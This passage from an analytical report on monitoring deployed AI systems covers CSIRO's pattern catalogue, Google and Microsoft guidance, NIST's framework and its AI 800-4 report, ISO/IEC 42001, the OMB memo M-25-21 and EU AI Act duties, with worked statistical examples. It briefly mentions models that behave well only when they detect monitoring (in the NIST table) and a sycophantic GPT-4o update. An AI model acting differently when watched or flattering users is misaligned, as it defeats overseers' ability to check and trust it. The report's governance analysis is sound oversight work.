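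The main entry on monitoring is CSIRO's *Continuous RAI Validator*, formerly the "continuous ethical validator" (RAI stands for responsible AI). It addresses systems that meet new data after release, and may learn from them, in ways the designers could not foresee. The operator needs to know whether such a system still complies with ethical rules and standards. The solution works in three steps:

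1. Software inside the deployed system observes the outcomes of its AI components, such as the route that a navigation system recommends.
2. It compares these outcomes with the responsible AI requirements, at times and a frequency that the team can configure.
3. When predefined conditions occur, it sends "version-based feedback" and a "rebuild alert". CSIRO does not define these terms. The feedback presumably links each result to the version of the system that produced it, and the alert tells the team that the system may need rebuilding.

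CSIRO uses "outcomes" to mean a system's consequences, that is, whether it brings the intended benefits and behaves appropriately. This focus is sensible because an accurate sepsis alert does no good if it never changes a patient's treatment. But the entry omits label delay, the wait to learn whether a prediction was right, which is far longer for a loan than for a recommended route.

The description of the validator is also unclear about when it should send an alert. In *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), the validator sends alerts when requirements "are met or breached". In the current version, it sends them when predefined conditions "regarding the RAI requirement" are met. An engineer can infer from the stated benefit that a rebuild should follow a failure, but the specification should make this explicit.

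The only drawback CSIRO lists is that the validator is hard to use for risks that are difficult to quantify. CSIRO's *Extensible, Adaptive and Dynamic RAI Risk Assessment*, an entry on reassessing risks throughout a system's life, has the same problem. This is a serious limitation because the researchers' 2021 paper rated the validator as highly relevant to all eight ethical principles. Some of the vaguer principles are partly measurable. For contestability, a bank could track the share of rejected applicants who asked for a human review and got one within 30 days. Human-centred values are much harder to quantify. CSIRO does not list false alarms, or the staff time needed to investigate them, as drawbacks of the validator.

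The entry's known uses are mostly commercial tools. Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor tracks changes in bias, Qualdo monitors data quality and drift, and Microsoft's Azure collects monitoring data. These examples show that software exists for parts of monitoring, but not that it has prevented any harm. The entry also states that ChatGPT can "reliably evaluate" whether its own answers contain made-up claims. This claim is too strong, given how often the results of OpenAI's later fact-checking grader differed from those of human reviewers.

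### A specification for a loan model

Suppose an engineer has to build this validator for a bank that makes 5,000 loans a month. In the past, 3% of its loans defaulted within six months. The table compares what CSIRO's entry provides with one set of choices the bank could make.

| Decision | CSIRO's entry | A possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A responsible AI requirement | Early defaults stay close to 3% |
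| Measure | Outcomes | Share of loans that default within six months |
| Reference data | Left open | Loans of the same age from the year before launch |
| Threshold | "Predefined conditions" | 180 or more defaults among one month's 5,000 loans |
| Frequency | Configurable | Monthly |
| Groups | Left open | Separate results for men and women, and for each age band |
| Records | Version-based feedback | The versions of the model, data and code behind each decision |
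| Recipient | Left open | The head of credit risk |
| Response | Rebuild | Check the data first, then restrict large loans, and retrain only if the cause is concept drift |

The entry touches on six of the nine decisions, but the engineer still has to make all of them. The choice of threshold, for example, affects both how often false alarms occur and which changes are detected. If nothing has changed, the bank should expect about 150 early defaults among 5,000 loans. Assuming that borrowers default independently, a threshold of 180 would cause a false alarm about once in ten years and detect a rise in the default rate from 3% to 4% in the first affected group of loans about 93% of the time. A threshold of 160 would cause two or three false alarms a year. With a threshold of 300, the validator would almost certainly not raise an alarm even if early defaults rose by half. An engineer could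 choose any of these thresholds and still be following the pattern. The only response it includes, a rebuild, would also be a mistake if a broken data feed had caused the alarm.

Other entries in the catalogue fill some of the gaps. One covers writing requirements that a team can verify, and another covers contracts that make particular roles accountable. The 2023 paper suggests appointing a person to lead testing for each ethical principle, who would receive the reports when monitoring detects bias. It also describes a "mode switcher" that lets an operator turn a model off or have a person review its decisions. Either step would often be a better first response than rebuilding the model. Together, these entries provide most of the parts of a monitoring plan, but they don't give any numbers to use in it.

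CSIRO has good reason not to supply numbers, because the same catalogue has to serve car makers and banks, and the history of the PSI cut-offs shows the risk of copying a threshold from one setting to another. But CSIRO could tell engineers how to choose a threshold. For example, it could ask every team to state the smallest change it needs to detect, how soon it needs to detect it, and how many false alarms it will accept. The same advice would work for a navigation system and a loan model.

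### Logging, versioning and drift detection

When the validator raises an alarm, engineers still have to find out what went wrong. CSIRO's *RAI Black Box* describes a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, for investigating accidents and near misses. The recorder continuously stores the system's inputs, internal state and decisions, what the system and its operator did, and the effects. For a loan, the bank could record the application, the score, any override by an underwriter and the repayments. CSIRO leaves the designer to decide what to record and where to store it.

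The black box entry lists only one drawback, the privacy risk of recording sensitive data. CSIRO's *Audit trail*, a shorter entry on much the same idea, lists slower performance and extra development work. A team that reads only one entry will miss some of the drawbacks. The black box's known uses are research projects and proposals, including one for social robots, so it has less commercial backing than the validator.

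Versioning is more mature. Most of the people interviewed in 2021 already used software to track versions of their code. A model also depends on its training data and settings, and CSIRO's *Co-Versioning Registry* links each deployed model to the exact versions of its code, data and settings. Several commercial and open-source tools can do this. Tracking all of these versions adds complexity, and CSIRO's *Multi-Level Co-Versioning* warns that capturing every dependency is hard when a large system changes often.

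Version records can help a bank find the cause of an alarm. Suppose it assigns applicants at random to an old or a new version of its model, and each version approves 2,500 loans. After six months, 200 of the 5,000 loans have defaulted instead of the expected 150. If the old version approved 75 of the 200 and the new version 125, the update is probably the cause, because chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in 10,000. If each approved about 100, the bank should look for a cause that affects both, such as rising interest rates or a fault in shared data. The bank can make this comparison only if it recorded which version assessed each applicant.

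*Responsible Design Patterns for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Al Harbi, Tidjon and Khomh, 2023), by researchers outside CSIRO, proposes a separate pattern for "ethical drift", a system's gradual departure from its ethical principles as developers retrain it or use it in new settings. The pattern calls for monitoring concept drift, data drift and changes in the model's behaviour, but specifies no measures or thresholds. The paper also proposes automated systems that take immediate corrective action when they detect ethical drift, but a false alarm could then trigger a harmful change to a model that was working well.

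Al Harbi and colleagues say they validated their patterns through a survey of experts recruited on LinkedIn. Their reported percentages are all multiples of 12.5, which suggests eight respondents. The survey asked about current practices and tools, so it cannot show whether the new patterns work. One respondent reported using a responsible AI pattern catalogue, but CSIRO was among the participating organisations, so this may not indicate wider adoption.

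### Google's and Microsoft's guidance

Google's *Responsible AI practices* offers advice to developers in general. Several of its recommendations bear on monitoring:

- Use several measures, including the rates of false positives and false negatives for each subgroup.
- Test the statistics of a system's inputs to find unexpected changes.
- Build in checks, so that the system makes no prediction if an important input is missing.
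- Before updating a deployed model, analyse how the new version differs from the old one.
- Leave time in the product's schedule to fix problems that appear after release.

Measuring error rates for each subgroup could reveal that a hiring tool rejects suitable women more often than suitable men, which New York's bias audits can miss. The check for missing inputs is precise enough to program, and an engineer can test it by deleting an input. However, it would not stop a loan model from using incomes recorded at a twelfth of their true value.

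Google also recommends testing a system on a "gold standard" set of cases and updating that set regularly. The updates are essential because an unchanged loan model will get the same score on an old test set every month, however much its borrowers have changed. After an update, a lower score may only mean that the new cases are harder, which a team can check by running the model on both the old and new sets.

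Google illustrates the balance between missed cases and false alarms with a fire alarm, which should catch nearly every fire even if it sometimes goes off without one. The example is less helpful for a sepsis alert that makes staff examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. In both cases the right balance depends on the consequences of a missed case and a false alarm, which Google leaves the developer to work out.

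Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes how the company governs its own products. Executives with expertise in responsible AI oversee the company's policies and review test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch a product. After launch, Google conducts further assessments to find new risks and risks it has not yet reduced. The description of these assessments omits how often they happen and what result would make Google withdraw a product. In its summary of outcomes, Google lists more than 300 research papers and $120 million for AI education and training, but gives no figure for problems found after launch.

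The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook published in 2022, is more specific about procedure. Teams must list the methods they will use to monitor a system, including automatic alerts and ways for customers and the public to report problems. They must also record which events they will monitor, how often they will review them and how they will prioritize them. Each team chooses its own numbers, but a manager could easily see whether a plan lacks a review schedule.

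Outsiders can check little of this.

| Practice | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Google: measure errors for each subgroup | Partly, by testing a public product with their own examples |
| Google: test inputs for unexpected changes | No, because the data are inside the company |
| Google: compare a new version with the old one | Only if the company publishes the comparison |
| Google: publish model cards, which summarise a model's uses and limits | Yes |
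| Google: obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification for some products | Yes, but not the evidence behind the certificate |
| Microsoft: write a monitoring plan for each system | Only if the company publishes the plan |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Google has obtained certification for its Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace. A certificate is evidence that a management process exists, but not that a particular model still works well.

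Enforcement is mostly internal. At Google it depends largely on executive reviewers, and at Microsoft a central Office of Responsible AI oversees the standard. These reviewers and overseers work for the company whose product they might delay. Internal oversight can fail, as it did when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

Software can make internal rules harder to ignore. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) describe development systems that turn legal, safety and ethical requirements into rules a computer can check. If an updated model fails a required threshold, or the team cannot prove where it came from, the system blocks the release. Managers can still change the rules, but a log would show who changed them. Checking updates also won't catch problems that arise when a loan model stays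 the same but its borrowers change.

### How much evidence supports the tools

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which present a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report one done offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine (about 12%) evaluate monitoring in live production.

An offline evaluation might replay ten years of a bank's old loans and record when an alert would have gone off. This can show whether a method detects drift, but not whether anyone at the bank would have read the alert, found the cause and fixed it in time. A live evaluation can test all of those steps.

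The 12% figure is striking because Naveed and colleagues had already left out approaches that practitioners had neither developed nor used and that had no evidence of real deployment. Success on a benchmark or in a simulation was not enough for inclusion. If they had included academic methods tested only in those ways, the share with a live evaluation would have been even lower.

The figures cover only published evidence, and companies may have better private evidence. Of the 94 sources, 57 are grey literature, such as company blogs and product documentation, whose writers often have no reason to include a formal evaluation. Naveed and colleagues also considered only the top 200 Google results and excluded sources whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors, so some commercial tools may be missing. The counts do not show what proportion of companies test their monitoring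 or whether the 45 untested approaches work, and the nine evaluated live did not necessarily perform well.

The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where most of it comes from grey literature and vendors' claims. A bank choosing a tool to monitor its chatbot will therefore find less independent evidence than it would for a loan model. The bank could test the tool itself by adding known faults to a copy of the chatbot and counting how many the tool detects.

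Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, mostly academic, that put responsible AI into practice, and reached a similar conclusion. Many propose a design or prototype, but fewer test one in realistic production, over a long period or as part of an organisation's decision-making. The tools also tend to work in isolation. One may detect drift and another record a model's origins, but few systems connect an alarm to the model's history, the person responsible and the evidence a regulator would want to see.

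It is less certain that these 44 studies represent the field. The database search found 2,131 different records, of which two reviewers read 455 in full and accepted 29. They added 15 more from reference lists, citations and recent conferences. Their initial agreement on the full texts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.28, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. If each had accepted 10% of the 455 papers, a score of 0.28 would mean that both accepted about 16 and disagreed on about 59. They settled their disagreements by discussion, but another pair of reviewers might have chosen a noticeably different set. The finding that realistic tests are uncommon is more reliable than any exact proportion, especially since Naveed and colleagues found the same with different search terms and many more industry sources.

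### Scope, detail and enforceability

The guidance from CSIRO and Google covers almost any AI system and addresses failures of fairness, reliability, privacy and safety. It is therefore relevant to systems that binding rules leave out, such as a bank's customer chatbot, which SR 26-2 does not cover. CSIRO has also mapped its catalogue to the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, so a team can look up which patterns may help with a given requirement. Using a pattern does not by itself make a system compliant.

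Microsoft's standard has the most useful detail on organising a team's work, and CSIRO's catalogue has the most useful detail on designing the software around a model. Microsoft, CSIRO and Google don't specify how far a model's performance must fall before a team should act. The statistical methods in the section on loan models would help a bank more with setting that threshold.

Outsiders cannot enforce any of this guidance unless someone makes it binding. A bank that buys a loan model could do this by requiring the supplier, in their contract, to report monthly on early defaults for each version of the model. The contract could also set a threshold at which the supplier must investigate and the bank may stop paying. A large bank can probably insist on such terms, but a small one may have to accept whatever monitoring the supplier offers.

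## The NIST and ISO frameworks and the rule for US agencies

Voluntary guidance can become binding when a buyer writes it into a supplier's contract or a government orders its own departments to follow it. The best-known voluntary frameworks for managing AI risks come from the US standards agency NIST and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. In April 2025 the White House ordered federal agencies to adopt similar practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as software that helps doctors review breast exams or matches faces for immigration officers.

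### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "Map" identifies a system's context and risks, "Measure" assesses the risks, and "Manage" deals with them. Each function contains numbered outcomes for the organisation to achieve, several of which concern systems already in use.

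| Outcome | What should be in place | What a bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.4 | Monitoring of the system and its components in production | Compare early defaults with those on earlier loans of the same age |
| Measure 3.1 | People and methods to track known and unexpected risks | Have an analyst review complaints and overrides |
| Measure 3.2 | A way to track risks that are hard to measure | Have experts read a sample of chatbot conversations |
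| Manage 2.4 | The means and responsibility to switch off a system that departs from its intended use | Authorise the head of credit risk to suspend the model |
| Manage 4.1 | A monitoring plan that covers user feedback, appeals, overrides, incidents, changes and retirement | Write the plan before launch and test it |
| Manage 4.3 | Procedures for tracking errors and informing the people affected | Contact applicants whom a faulty data feed caused the bank to refuse |

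NIST's online Playbook suggests ways to achieve each outcome. For Measure 2.4, it suggests comparing results in production with results from testing, and using statistical tests or expert judgement to assess changes in inputs and outputs. It also recommends automatic alerts, and checks against true outcomes as they become available. The Playbook is more helpful on methods than CSIRO's continuous validator, but it doesn't recommend a sample size, significance level or frequency of checks. A bank could follow the advice and still get the hundreds of false alarms a year described in the section on loan models.

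The framework also calls for organisations to record which risks they will not or cannot measure. A manager can then see what a monitoring plan leaves out.

NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The outcomes in the table don't depend on those references, but removing them could affect NIST's advice on bias.

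### What NIST's 2026 report found missing

In March 2026 NIST published AI 800-4, the report by Rao and colleagues introduced in the first section. It draws on three online workshops from April and May 2025, one with 33 participants from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of over 250. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the participants' remarks and the papers' findings into six categories of monitoring.

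| Category | What the team checks | Example of a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | High-quality labels are often late, costly or unavailable |
| Operational | Whether the service is reliable | Logs are scattered across many servers |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Users ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy users answer |
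| Security | Attacks, misuse and deception | A model may behave well only when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | Rules change and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | A harm spread across thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Other difficulties affect every category:

- **Methods.** Participants lacked trusted standards for choosing measures and tools. Some didn't know what to do after finding an anomaly.
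- **Visibility.** A company that builds a product on another company's model often cannot see how that model works or what data it learned from.
- **Pace.** Suppliers release new features faster than customers can check them, and human reviewers cannot keep up with rapid growth in use.
- **Incentives.** Customers may not pay for monitoring, and companies have little reason to report their own incidents.
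- **Resources.** Monitoring long tasks by agents is expensive, and qualified staff are scarce.

The workshops are good evidence that practitioners face these problems, but they don't show how common each one is. NIST invited the participants to the two smaller events, and staff took notes instead of recording the discussions. At the largest event, where people could choose more than one role, about 84 of the 157 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI systems. The search for papers ended in June 2025, so it missed later methods such as Zhang and colleagues' way of combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases.

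A "gap" in the report can also mean that a method exists but nobody has agreed to use it. For example, one participant asked how to detect when a model "becomes stale". Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test does this for any system whose true labels eventually become available, but detection is harder for a chatbot whose answers never receive labels.

Rao and colleagues group the open questions under five headings:

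- **Who** should monitor a system, and who should fix the problems they find?
- **What** should they measure, and should this depend on the level of risk?
- **When** should they check, at regular intervals or after events such as an update?
- **Why** monitor, given that organisations also carry out audits and other risk management?
- **How** should they combine automated checks with human ones, and which tests from before release are still useful?

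A loan model needs regular checks because its borrowers can change, and an extra check after each update because the model has changed. New York's bias audits differ from monitoring in that employers do not have to act on a bad result.

AI 800-4 can help a team find omissions in its plan. A hospital that tracks a sepsis model's accuracy and outages might notice that it never checks how doctors respond to the alerts. But the hospital would still have to find a suitable measure and decide what result should cause concern. Rao and colleagues describe documenting the challenges as their main contribution, and NIST asked for comments in its 9 March announcement, *New Report*, while it considered how best to help. The report's list of missing methods is a research agenda, and would become guidance only if someone supplied the methods and explained when to use them.

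This matters for any rule that requires effective monitoring without describing it. Two organisations can interpret such a rule very differently, and an inspector has no agreed standard for judging either plan inadequate. The inspector can check whether a plan exists much more easily than whether it works.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must decide what to monitor, which methods to use, when to measure and when to analyse the results, and must keep records as evidence. It must also carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the system, and correct any failure to meet the requirements.

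An annex lists controls for particular activities. One is to define what each AI system needs in operation, including at least performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Another is to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use. The accompanying advice covers data drift and concept drift. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the decision in writing, and it chooses its own measures and thresholds.

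An organisation can follow the standard privately or pay an independent body to certify that it does. Auditors read its procedures, interview staff and examine a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with checks at least once a year. The certificate confirms that the management system meets the standard, but the auditors do not test the models.

A bank could therefore be certified while using the threshold of 300 early defaults from the previous section, which is far too high to be useful. It would have followed its procedure if it checked the number of early defaults every month, recorded the result and reported it to managers. A good auditor might question the threshold, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no number to compare it with.

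Sampling can also miss failures to follow the procedure. If a company has 200 models and has stopped monitoring ten of them, an auditor who examines ten at random has about a 59% chance of missing all the neglected ones. Auditors can improve these odds by choosing the riskiest models.

A certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a supplier with no monitoring procedure is unlikely to find a gradual decline in performance. The buyer should check that the certificate covers the product they are buying, then ask for that product's recent monitoring results.

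### M-25-21 and high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues management rules for federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), an OMB memorandum known as M-25-21, replaced a Biden administration memorandum but kept many of its safeguards. It covers agencies throughout the executive branch, including independent regulators. It does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its safeguards.

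The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used as a principal basis for decisions in areas such as medical diagnosis, policing, benefits and federal hiring is high-impact. An agency can document why a particular use does not meet the definition. For each high-impact use, it must follow seven minimum practices:

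1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review.
3. Monitor performance and possible harm.
4. Train the people who operate the system.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

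Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. They must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. They must also have a plan for suspending a system that performs poorly, and must stop using it if they cannot adequately reduce the risks.

Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, although the agency should still apply the practices where feasible. The officer can also waive a practice for a specific system if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, confirm every year that it is still valid, and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

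For high-impact AI, Vought's memo M-25-21 requires testing and "periodic human review", where feasible. Rao and colleagues cite the memo for its requirements on "continuous monitoring", a phrase that suggests a more demanding practice. Monitoring must be designed to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its context, which includes drift and faulty updates. Each agency chooses its own measures, thresholds and frequency.

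For example, suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims for possible fraud, and 10% of the flags are wrong. Once a year, an official reviews 50 flagged claims and raises an alarm if ten or more were wrong. If the share of wrong flags doubles to 20%, each review has about a 44% chance of missing the change. It also cannot find fraudulent claims that the model failed to flag. The agency could still argue that it had carried out periodic human review.

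The words "where feasible" add to the problem, because an agency could cite the lack of agreed methods in AI 800-4 as a reason for doing little. That would be a weak excuse for the fraud model, since officials can investigate a random sample of claims and use the results as labels. It would be more persuasive for a chatbot's long-term effects on its users. More monitoring may also mean storing more sensitive records. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

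### What agencies have reported

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to report on safeguards only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed. Agencies answered a multiple-choice question about whether they had a process for finding harm to performance, security, privacy and civil rights. Like an ISO certificate, a complete answer does not show what the process found, because the form had no field for it.

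Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the 445. An independent tally of OMB's data, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, counts 40 high-impact uses with monitoring in place, 87 with monitoring in progress and 318 with no answer. Treating all 318 as unmonitored would exaggerate the problem, because agencies did not have to answer for uses still in development or on trial.

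Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in agencies' inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies had prepared most of these inventories before the April deadline, so the figure does not show how many missed it. A blank field also doesn't prove that a safeguard was missing.

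After the deadline, FedScoop, a news site about government technology, contacted 28 agencies. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes responses and inventories that varied widely.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Had paused or ended any use that did not comply |
| Veterans Affairs | Answered the safeguard questions for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
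| NASA | Stated that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed monitoring as unfinished |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Removed the high-impact label from two deployed uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Had not posted updated inventories |

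The rule led some agencies to review their systems and, by the Labor Department's account, to stop using those that fell short. But agencies did not apply the duty to stop everywhere. FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, in January, before it had finished the protocols for monitoring the app. ICE's parent department, Homeland Security, did not update its inventory until July.

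That update filled in most of the missing answers but raised new doubts, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). ICE moved a tool that reads licence plates, in operation since September 2025, from "deployed" back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard entries, all marked "in progress". Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from an identity tool for travellers and deleted its completed safeguard entries, giving no reason in the inventory. ICE also retired two high-impact tools, one that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond and one that screened résumés. The inventory did not establish whether the rule was the cause.

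### The high-impact label and human review

Agencies have rarely used waivers. In April the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use, according to FedScoop. It waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not classify the tool as high-impact. Deciding that a use is not high-impact has a much larger effect than waiving one practice, because it removes all seven duties.

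Agencies classified 110 uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter called this definition "extremely narrow". Some of the decisions were probably right, since an ordinary office assistant does not need the same safeguards as a medical device. Brookings found that 85% of the uses it could match to earlier inventories kept their higher-risk status under the new definition, but 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice.

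In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is usually not high-impact. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the evidence and the AI's logic provides a separate justification for the decision, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

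This argument works only for applicants whose evidence the official reviews. Suppose a tool ranks 500 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 20 applications. The official's judgement may well be the main basis for choosing among those 20, but the ranking has in effect rejected the other 480. If the tool unfairly ranks women lower, reading the top applications will not reveal this bias. OPM accepts that some uses will still be high-impact, and an agency could monitor selection rates voluntarily.

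Human review also requires staff. In October, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a person involved in AI decisions "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If other agencies have the same problem, the human review that justifies exempting a tool from monitoring may become superficial.

The Department of Homeland Security has given its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that these waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). The waivers must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so on paper they cannot override the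 duties in M-25-21.

### Scope, detail and enforceability

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI system and most kinds of risk | The activities an organisation includes in its management system | High-impact uses at federal agencies, with exemptions for pilots and national security |
| Detail | Outcomes and suggested methods, but no thresholds or frequency | Procedures and records; the organisation chooses measures, thresholds and timing | Seven practices and a fixed deadline; the agency chooses how to monitor |
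| Enforceability | Voluntary | Voluntary; a certification body can refuse or withdraw a certificate | Binding on agencies, under OMB's oversight |

Legislators can give the voluntary frameworks some legal force without making them compulsory. Texas's AI law, in effect since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. The original version of Colorado's 2024 law had a comparable defence, but only for companies that also corrected the violation.

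M-25-21 goes further by requiring agencies to stop uses that do not comply, but it sets no fine. Each agency's own staff decide whether a use is high-impact, review its impact assessment and grant any waivers, though OMB can demand their records. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone who wrongly lost benefits because of an unmonitored model would have to rely on an appeal or another law.

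## Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make monitoring a legal duty for companies as well as public bodies. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must track performance after sale, the deployer must monitor the system in use, and both must act on serious problems. In July 2026, days before most of these duties were due to start, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028. The law firm Osborne Clarke published the combined text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

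A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside check before sale, such as a medical device or a lift, or because its use is on the Act's own list. The list includes hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, policing and asylum, but not the detection of financial fraud. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. A provider that does this must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

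### From automatic logs to incident reports

The duties form a chain in which each step depends on information from an earlier one.

1. The provider designs the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The Act specifies what these logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The provider and deployer each keep the logs they control for at least six months.
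2. The provider writes instructions for use. They state the system's expected accuracy, the measures used and, "when appropriate", how well the system works for particular groups.
3. Under Article 72, the provider runs a post-market monitoring system. It collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. It follows a written plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation.
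4. Under Article 26, the deployer monitors the system on the basis of the instructions and informs the provider "where relevant". If it has reason to think the system poses an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must alert the provider and the national regulator and stop using the system.
5. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform deployers.
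6. Under Article 73, the provider reports serious incidents to the regulator in the country where they happened.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers the same harms as the code of practice for general-purpose models, except cybersecurity breaches. It includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and it covers incidents that the system causes indirectly. The provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", ten days for a death and 15 days for other harm. These deadlines match the code's, except that the code's two-day limit does not cover widespread infringements. The first report may be incomplete.

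For most high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, the provider itself verifies that its monitoring matches its documentation, and no outsider checks the monitoring plan before the system goes on sale.

### A benefits tool whose errors rise for women

Suppose a company sells a tool that scores applications for unemployment benefit and recommends whether to grant or refuse them. A national benefits agency starts using it in January 2028, after the postponed rules have begun to apply. Each month 2,000 eligible women and 3,000 eligible men apply, and the tool wrongly recommends refusing 4% of each group.

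In March 2028 the agency introduces a new application form that sends the tool only an applicant's main job, so people with several part-time jobs seem to have worked too few hours to qualify. This affects more women than men, and the error rate for eligible women rises to 10%, while the rate for men hardly changes. If caseworkers follow the recommendations, the agency refuses 200 eligible women a month instead of 80.

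One in four wrongly refused women appeals, and an appeal takes eight months. The number of successful appeals by women therefore starts to rise in November 2028, from 20 a month to 50. By then the agency has wrongly refused about 960 additional women.

| When | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Company | Build in logs; write the instructions and the monitoring plan |
| Before first use | Agency | Assess the effects on fundamental rights; assign trained staff to oversee the tool; check that it is registered |
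| From January 2028 | Company | Collect and analyse data on the tool's performance |
| From January 2028 | Agency | Monitor the tool as the instructions describe; pass on relevant findings |
| March 2028 | Agency | Make sure the data from the new form suit the tool's purpose |
| November 2028, when appeals reveal a risk | Agency | Tell the company and the regulator without undue delay; suspend the tool |
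| Once the company knows | Company | Investigate with the agency; correct or disable the tool immediately if it breaks the Act's requirements, and inform other customers |
| If this is a serious incident | Agency | Tell the company immediately, then the regulator |
| If this is a serious incident | Company | Report it within 15 days at most |
| Within seven days of the report | Regulator | Take appropriate measures |

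To preserve evidence, the company must also inform the regulator before it alters the tool in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The agency can protect applicants in the meantime by suspending the tool and deciding cases by hand.

### Where the chain can break

The company has the main duty to analyse the tool's performance, but the agency holds the application forms and the results of appeals. If the tool runs on the agency's own computers, the company may not see the scores. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26 does not require the agency to send appeal results at regular intervals. The company could require monthly figures in its contract, but a large public agency might refuse.

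The agency's own duty depends on the instructions. If these don't mention comparing women with men, the agency could track overall errors, which rise only from 4% to 6.4%, and argue that it has complied. A more useful instruction would be to re-examine a random sample of refusals, which the Act permits but doesn't require. Suppose the tool normally recommends refusing 500 women a month, 80 of them wrongly, and the new form raises these numbers to 620 and 200. If officials re-examined 100 of these cases each month and raised an alarm when at least 25 were wrong, they would have about a 95% chance of detecting the fault in its first month and would get a false alarm about once in six years.

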